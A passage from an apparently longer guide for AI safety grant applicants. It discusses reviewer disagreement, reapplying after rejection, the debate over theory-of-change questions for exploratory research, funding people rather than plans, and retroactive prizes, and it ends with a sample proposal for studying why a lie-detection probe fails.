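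The safest approach is to write the draft yourself and use AI to look for gaps, such as a missing cost or an undefined term. The choice is harder for people writing in a second language, but slightly awkward English is unlikely to get a clear plan rejected, and applicants who use AI to translate can say so in one line.

### How much is chance

Expert reviewers often disagree about the same application. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications using the NIH's procedure (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 2018). On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications. The reviewers also disagreed about how much a given number of weaknesses should lower a score.

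The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers were trying to rank good proposals. They would surely have agreed more if some had been hopeless. The finding therefore applies best to applications like the Long-Term Future Fund's borderline cases, and not to projects that are out of scope or have no plan.

This is a strong argument for applying to several funders. Suppose one grantmaker in three would fund the engineer's project. A single application gives her a 33% chance, and three independent ones give her about 70%. The real gain will be smaller, because funders talk to each other and share some tastes. Lightcone Commons also takes in applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so two of her applications could reach the same evaluator. Applying to more funders also doesn't help if no grantmaker would fund the project.

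Grantmakers rarely have time to give detailed feedback, so a rejected applicant should ask whether the main problem was the scope, the plan, the evidence about her, or the competition, which they can answer in one line. If it was the scope, she can send the same proposal to another funder. If it was the evidence, she can run another test before applying again. Reviewers differ a lot, so she should hesitate to rewrite the project because one of them disliked the method. If two people independently raise the same objection, she should change the proposal to address it.

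Many rejected applicants never apply again, which seems to reduce their later funding. Trattner and LaRosa describe a 2018 study by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt of early-career researchers in the Netherlands whose nearly identical review scores fell on either side of a funding cutoff. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers were less likely to apply again. The study did not find that the winners' advantage came from doing better research.

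Reapplying takes little work when the form is short. Applicants on Lightcone Commons can edit their proposals at any time after submitting them, so the engineer could add her first results as soon as she has them.

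## Does asking for a theory of change penalize exploratory research?

Most funders want applicants to explain how a project would reduce the risk from AI. That is hard to do honestly for exploratory research, because the applicant doesn't know what she will find. Elizabeth Van Nostrand argued in *Grant applications and grand narratives* (2023) that the usual way of asking about impact pushes people to exaggerate. Some readers replied that a funder with a purpose has to ask about impact. Several grantmakers would rather judge the applicant than the plan.

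### The case against the question

Van Nostrand writes literature reviews and runs small projects, including some on health. She had applied to Lightspeed Grants, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. Lightspeed and the Long-Term Future Fund asked, in the same wording, what impact a project would have "on the world", what its goal was, how the applicant would know they had achieved it, and what the path to impact was.

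One of her projects gave nutrition tests to vegans in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good they can. She thought it was a good project, but it felt "small and sad" next to that question. She felt an urge to overstate its impact and her certainty. Then she wanted to quit, because lying was wrong and her honest answer seemed too weak to write down.

She thinks the question does harm in several ways. The people best at writing a grand story are those who don't care whether it is true. Underconfident people undersell good work or never apply, and a funder can't correct for an application it never receives. Funders try to solve this by urging everyone to apply, which makes more work for evaluators and wastes the time of people whose projects will never get funding.

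Applicants can also expand a project beyond what they want to do. While applying to Lightspeed for money to review the research on stimulants, Van Nostrand found herself adding a protocol that individuals could use to test their own medication. She didn't want to develop one, so she removed it before submitting. She blames the addition mostly on questions about how a project might expand.

Insiders have an advantage too. Van Nostrand once wrote that a project would improve reasoning within effective altruism and gave no further justification. It worked, but she had a good idea of how the judges thought, and Lightspeed had said it would ask follow-up questions. A stranger with an equally good project might not have known how much justification to give.

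She objects to vague plans, and calls "do technical alignment research" a stupid plan because it contains no specifics. In the comments under her post, she tentatively ranks a good model with an ambitious vision based on it first, a good model with modest goals second, and a mediocre model with a grand vision last. By a good model she means an understanding of the problem that is reasonably accurate and, probably more important, keeps improving with feedback from the project.

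She objects mainly to the last step in a theory of change, from a useful result to a better world. She gives the example of Guesstimate, a tool for rough calculations with uncertain numbers. Its creator could easily have explained why such calculations are hard and how software would help. It would have been much harder to explain what better rough calculations would do for the world, and she thinks a funder should have accepted the application without that explanation.

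Van Nostrand suggests that funders drop the words "on the world" and ask about the goal, the feedback along the way, and how applicants will know whether they have succeeded. Funders could also publish a list of intermediate goals, such as making AI safety researchers more productive, that applicants don't need to justify further. Applicants could let someone else explain why their goal matters, or compare their project with one the funder has already supported. Van Nostrand later suggested asking for outcomes at several levels of luck, from the 5th percentile to the 99.9th, so that applicants could describe both a dream and a result that a funder could hold them to.

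### Why funders ask anyway

Lightcone Infrastructure, which ran Lightspeed, was looking for projects that might substantially improve humanity's future. A fund with that purpose has to ask how a project serves it, or it will pay for good work that another funder should support. Lightcone also told applicants that it wanted only basic information in plain language, and that the form should take one to two hours. Van Nostrand may have been trying to tell a grander story than the funder wanted, which is understandable given the wording.

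A commenter on her post argued that changing the wording wouldn't remove the pressure to exaggerate, because any funder that wants a lot of impact per dollar gives applicants a reason to claim a lot. He thought reviewers should reward careful estimates and discount inflated ones, which would also discourage applicants from fooling themselves. An honest estimate might show applicants that their project belongs with another funder, or that they should do something else.

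Another commenter went further, arguing that how easily an applicant can explain a project's path to large impact is evidence about the project. A system that monitors wastewater for new pandemics has an obvious path to worldwide impact, while testing vegans for deficiencies doesn't. Better medical care for leading researchers on existential risk might have one, so the question could push an applicant towards a better version of her idea.

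Van Nostrand later reported a case that weakens her own argument. The Long-Term Future Fund had supported a project whose benefits were hard to measure. The application named an intermediate goal and let the fund's managers decide whether they valued it. She took this as mild evidence that the approach works and that application forms needn't spell it out. She added that the applicant was reasonably well connected and probably had good references.

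Her critics are right that somebody has to connect the work to the funder's purpose, but a grantmaker who has read hundreds of applications can often do this better than a newcomer. If the engineer shows that she can find out why lie detectors fail, she shouldn't also need to estimate how much the finding would lower the chance of human extinction.

Manifund lists Van Nostrand among the evaluators for Lightcone Commons, so at least one potential reader of applications there has argued publicly for accepting an intermediate goal.

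### Funding people instead of plans

Some grantmakers would give plans less weight. Stuart Buck, who was vice president of research at the foundation Arnold Ventures, replied to Van Nostrand that such questions are good for selecting "people who are good at bullshitting". He also worried that some of the most valuable discoveries, such as penicillin, come from people who weren't thinking about impact. His method was to choose an important problem, find talented people already working on it, perhaps in their spare time, and fund those who mainly lacked money. Buck is now also a Lightcone Commons evaluator.

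Manifund similarly advises its regrantors to "fund people, not projects". It compares them to startup investors, who often care more about the founders than the first idea. Since regrantors decide alone, they can act on their judgement of a person even when the project is speculative. The GTR AI Safety Fund also says it funds people rather than set projects, although it still requires a written proposal.

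A 2026 post, *What's wrong with grantmaking? And how do we fix it?*, objects to requiring each applicant to work out what the field needs, design a project to meet that need, and show that she is the right person to run it. Someone could be excellent at running experiments but poor at judging what the field is missing. The post's author, who is developing a BlueDot course on grantmaking, proposes that funders publish detailed project plans and then look for people to carry them out.

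The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already lets people submit project proposals they don't expect to lead. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for each published idea. Such proposals would help an engineer who wants a good problem to work on, but they would do less for exploratory research, since nobody can write a detailed plan for a question that researchers haven't yet found.

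### Can reviewers spot bluff?

The impact question does less harm if reviewers can reliably see through exaggeration. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026), Max Harms, who runs the Corrigibility Research Fund, describes in unusual detail how he tries to do this. He expects many applicants to lie outright. He says most of his time should go to applications where he can't tell whether the project is very promising or the applicant is trying to trick him.

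Harms read more than 100 applications and sorted them into "not promising", "promising" and "very promising". He then had Anthropic's model Claude assess 93 of them separately, using his written criteria. Their initial ratings matched 73% of the time. When they disagreed about whether an application was promising at all, Harms looked again, and he came to agree with Claude on about 13% of the applications. He had initially overrated 9% and dismissed 4% that he later considered promising.

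These figures show that an expert who reads every application himself can change his mind about one in eight after a second look. They don't show how often he was fooled, because nobody knows which applicants were honest or which projects will succeed. He also held video calls with the finalists he was least sure about, which an SFF evaluator with nine minutes per application can't do for everyone.

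Claude often gave applicants credit when their technical claims matched the linked code, but Harms was worried about applicants hiding how little they understood, not about them inventing test results. Such applicants can use a funder's published views to sound convincing, and Claude twice accepted references to Harms's work that he thought were superficial.

Even perfect bluff detection would solve only part of Van Nostrand's problem, because it would stop exaggerators from winning but wouldn't get underconfident people to apply.

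### Do early plans predict results?

Van Nostrand's nutrition project is a small example of a project whose main effect wasn't in the plan. Many prominent effective altruists did get tested and some changed their supplements, but mostly because her post about iron led them to arrange the tests themselves. She hadn't known iron would be the main problem. Even if she had, she would have felt uncomfortable listing "impact by motivating others" as her plan.

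Three grants that Manifund's regrantors made in 2023 are larger examples. The outcomes come from Manifund's account of its best past grants:

| Recipient | Grant | Original purpose | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 | Find out whether a new approach to interpretability was viable | Became an organization, then merged with Resolution, which won a $160 million grant |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | Six months of independent research | Released a widely used software library; now leads model transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute |
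| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | A game about interpretability | Dropped the game and built open-source tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use |

Neuronpedia, which began as a game, is the best evidence here against judging a project by its first plan. A reviewer who asked only whether the game would reduce the risk from AI might have rejected it, and would have missed the chance to support the tools that followed.

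Timaeus shows that exploratory work can still have a clear goal. Its founders wanted to study how structure forms inside a model during training. Richardson writes in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that success meant finding out whether this research was worth pursuing, rather than producing a major result. The founders had a six-month plan and a detailed explanation of why the approach might work. They could answer Van Nostrand's narrower questions about goals and feedback without promising that their work would save the world.

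Manifund chose these cases while raising money for its next round, so they are weak evidence of how often such bets succeed. It defends the program as hits-based giving, and estimates that its stake in Timaeus would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. That estimate is based on later funding, which reflects what other funders thought of Timaeus rather than how much it reduced risk. Richardson, who works for Manifund, also described three grants he considered poor fits for the program. All three funded work by established organizations, and his objections included their size and the recipients' other funding. We can't use them to learn about small exploratory projects that failed.

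Biomedical research offers a more systematic comparison. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large US nonprofit, with similar scientists funded by the NIH. HHMI tolerates early failure and lets researchers change direction. The NIH grants had short review cycles, results defined in advance, and renewal rules that punished failure. The study tracked 73 scientists, appointed by HHMI between 1993 and 1995, through 2006, according to a news report on an early version that the Guild of Scientific Troubadours reposted as *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009).

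HHMI appoints scientists who are already successful, so a simple comparison would have been unfair to the NIH. The economists gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists whose records resembled those of HHMI's appointees. They also compared how each group's output changed over time, not just the totals. The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved into newer areas.

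This supports giving proven researchers time and room to fail, but it is weak evidence about application forms. HHMI's support differed from the NIH's in several ways, including its length and the feedback scientists received, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from asking for fewer defined results. HHMI may also have spotted promise that didn't show up in the scientists' records. Its appointees were established biologists, whereas many applicants for small AI safety grants have never published a paper.

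### Who gains when plans count for less?

A funder that gives less weight to plans has to rely more on what it knows about the applicants. *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* (2019) describes how this can help a scientist with a strong record get money to change fields or try an unconventional idea. Newcomers don't have this advantage because they have no such record.

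She may also lack the right contacts. Evan Hubinger, the main regrantor behind the Timaeus grant, had previously mentored one of its founders, Jesse Hoogland. Richardson considers this an ideal use of regranting, because Hubinger knew things about Hoogland that other funders didn't. But most applicants can't get that kind of access by writing a better proposal.

Harms has the same difficulty. He often learns more from who an applicant is than from the application, and he finds that people with a record of good work are less likely to be frauds. But he worries that judging applicants this way sends too much money to well-known people and makes the field insular, when supporting junior researchers and outsiders often does more good. His ideal applicant is a relative outsider who was already interested in the subject before his fund existed.

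Insiders have an advantage whether funders give more weight to grand plans or to the people applying, because they know what kind of story the judges will accept and the judges already know them. Newcomers would probably be worse off if funders stopped asking for plans, since a specific plan with a small result attached is one of the few things they can produce without anyone's help. They would benefit if funders asked only for the next useful result and how the applicant would recognize it.

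### Paying for finished work

Retroactive funding avoids much of the dispute because a funder can judge what a project achieved instead of predicting it. The Corrigibility Research Fund does this through prizes. Researchers don't have to apply, but anyone can email Harms to suggest work. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), he argues that prizes reward work already done, sometimes buy more research per dollar than grants, spare researchers the paperwork, and draw attention to good ideas.

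Harms (2026) reports in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* that the fund gave $27,000 in prizes in July and announced another $48,000 on 30 September. About two dozen researchers shared the money, averaging roughly $3,000 each. Rubi Hudson won $14,000 for work on designing AI goals that accept later changes. Harms hopes to award more than $60,000 in December.

By comparison, *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* puts the total for the fund's first eight ordinary grants at $132,000, an average of $16,500. Harms wants researchers to start with a grant and win prizes once their work has proved good. He would also welcome deals in which an investor backs a researcher and benefits from any later prize.

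Van Nostrand thinks retroactive funding might suit her better than any change to an application form. She does many small projects, takes her commitments very seriously, and has enough savings to wait for payment. Someone who needs the money for next month's rent can't wait. Retroactive prizes also depend on somebody's taste. Harms calls his awards more ad hoc than he would like and says they represent only his own perspective.

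### Describing an exploratory project

An exploratory researcher who needs money in advance can borrow Van Nostrand's suggestions without waiting for funders to change their forms. She can name an intermediate goal, say in one sentence who would use the result, and admit that she doesn't know what she will find. Suppose the engineer would rather investigate her probe's failures than test it on newer models. She might write:

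> My probe missed 59 of the 100 lies I tested it on, and I don't know why. I want to find a rule that predicts which lies a probe will miss, so that people who monitor AI models know when to use another method. In the first two weeks I will sort the lies by topic, length and the instructions that led to them, then train a second probe to see whether it misses the same ones. Then I will follow the most promising lead and post my notes every two weeks. I will count it as progress if a rule correctly sorts at least 75 of 100 new lies into caught and missed, since always guessing "missed" would get about 59 right. If no rule has passed that test by 30 April 2027, three months after I start, I will publish my notes and stop. A modest outcome would be a public set of missed lies and a list of explanations that failed. My median guess is a rule that works on one model. The best outcome, which I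 give about a 1 in 20 chance, is a rule that also works on newer models and shows how to build a better probe.
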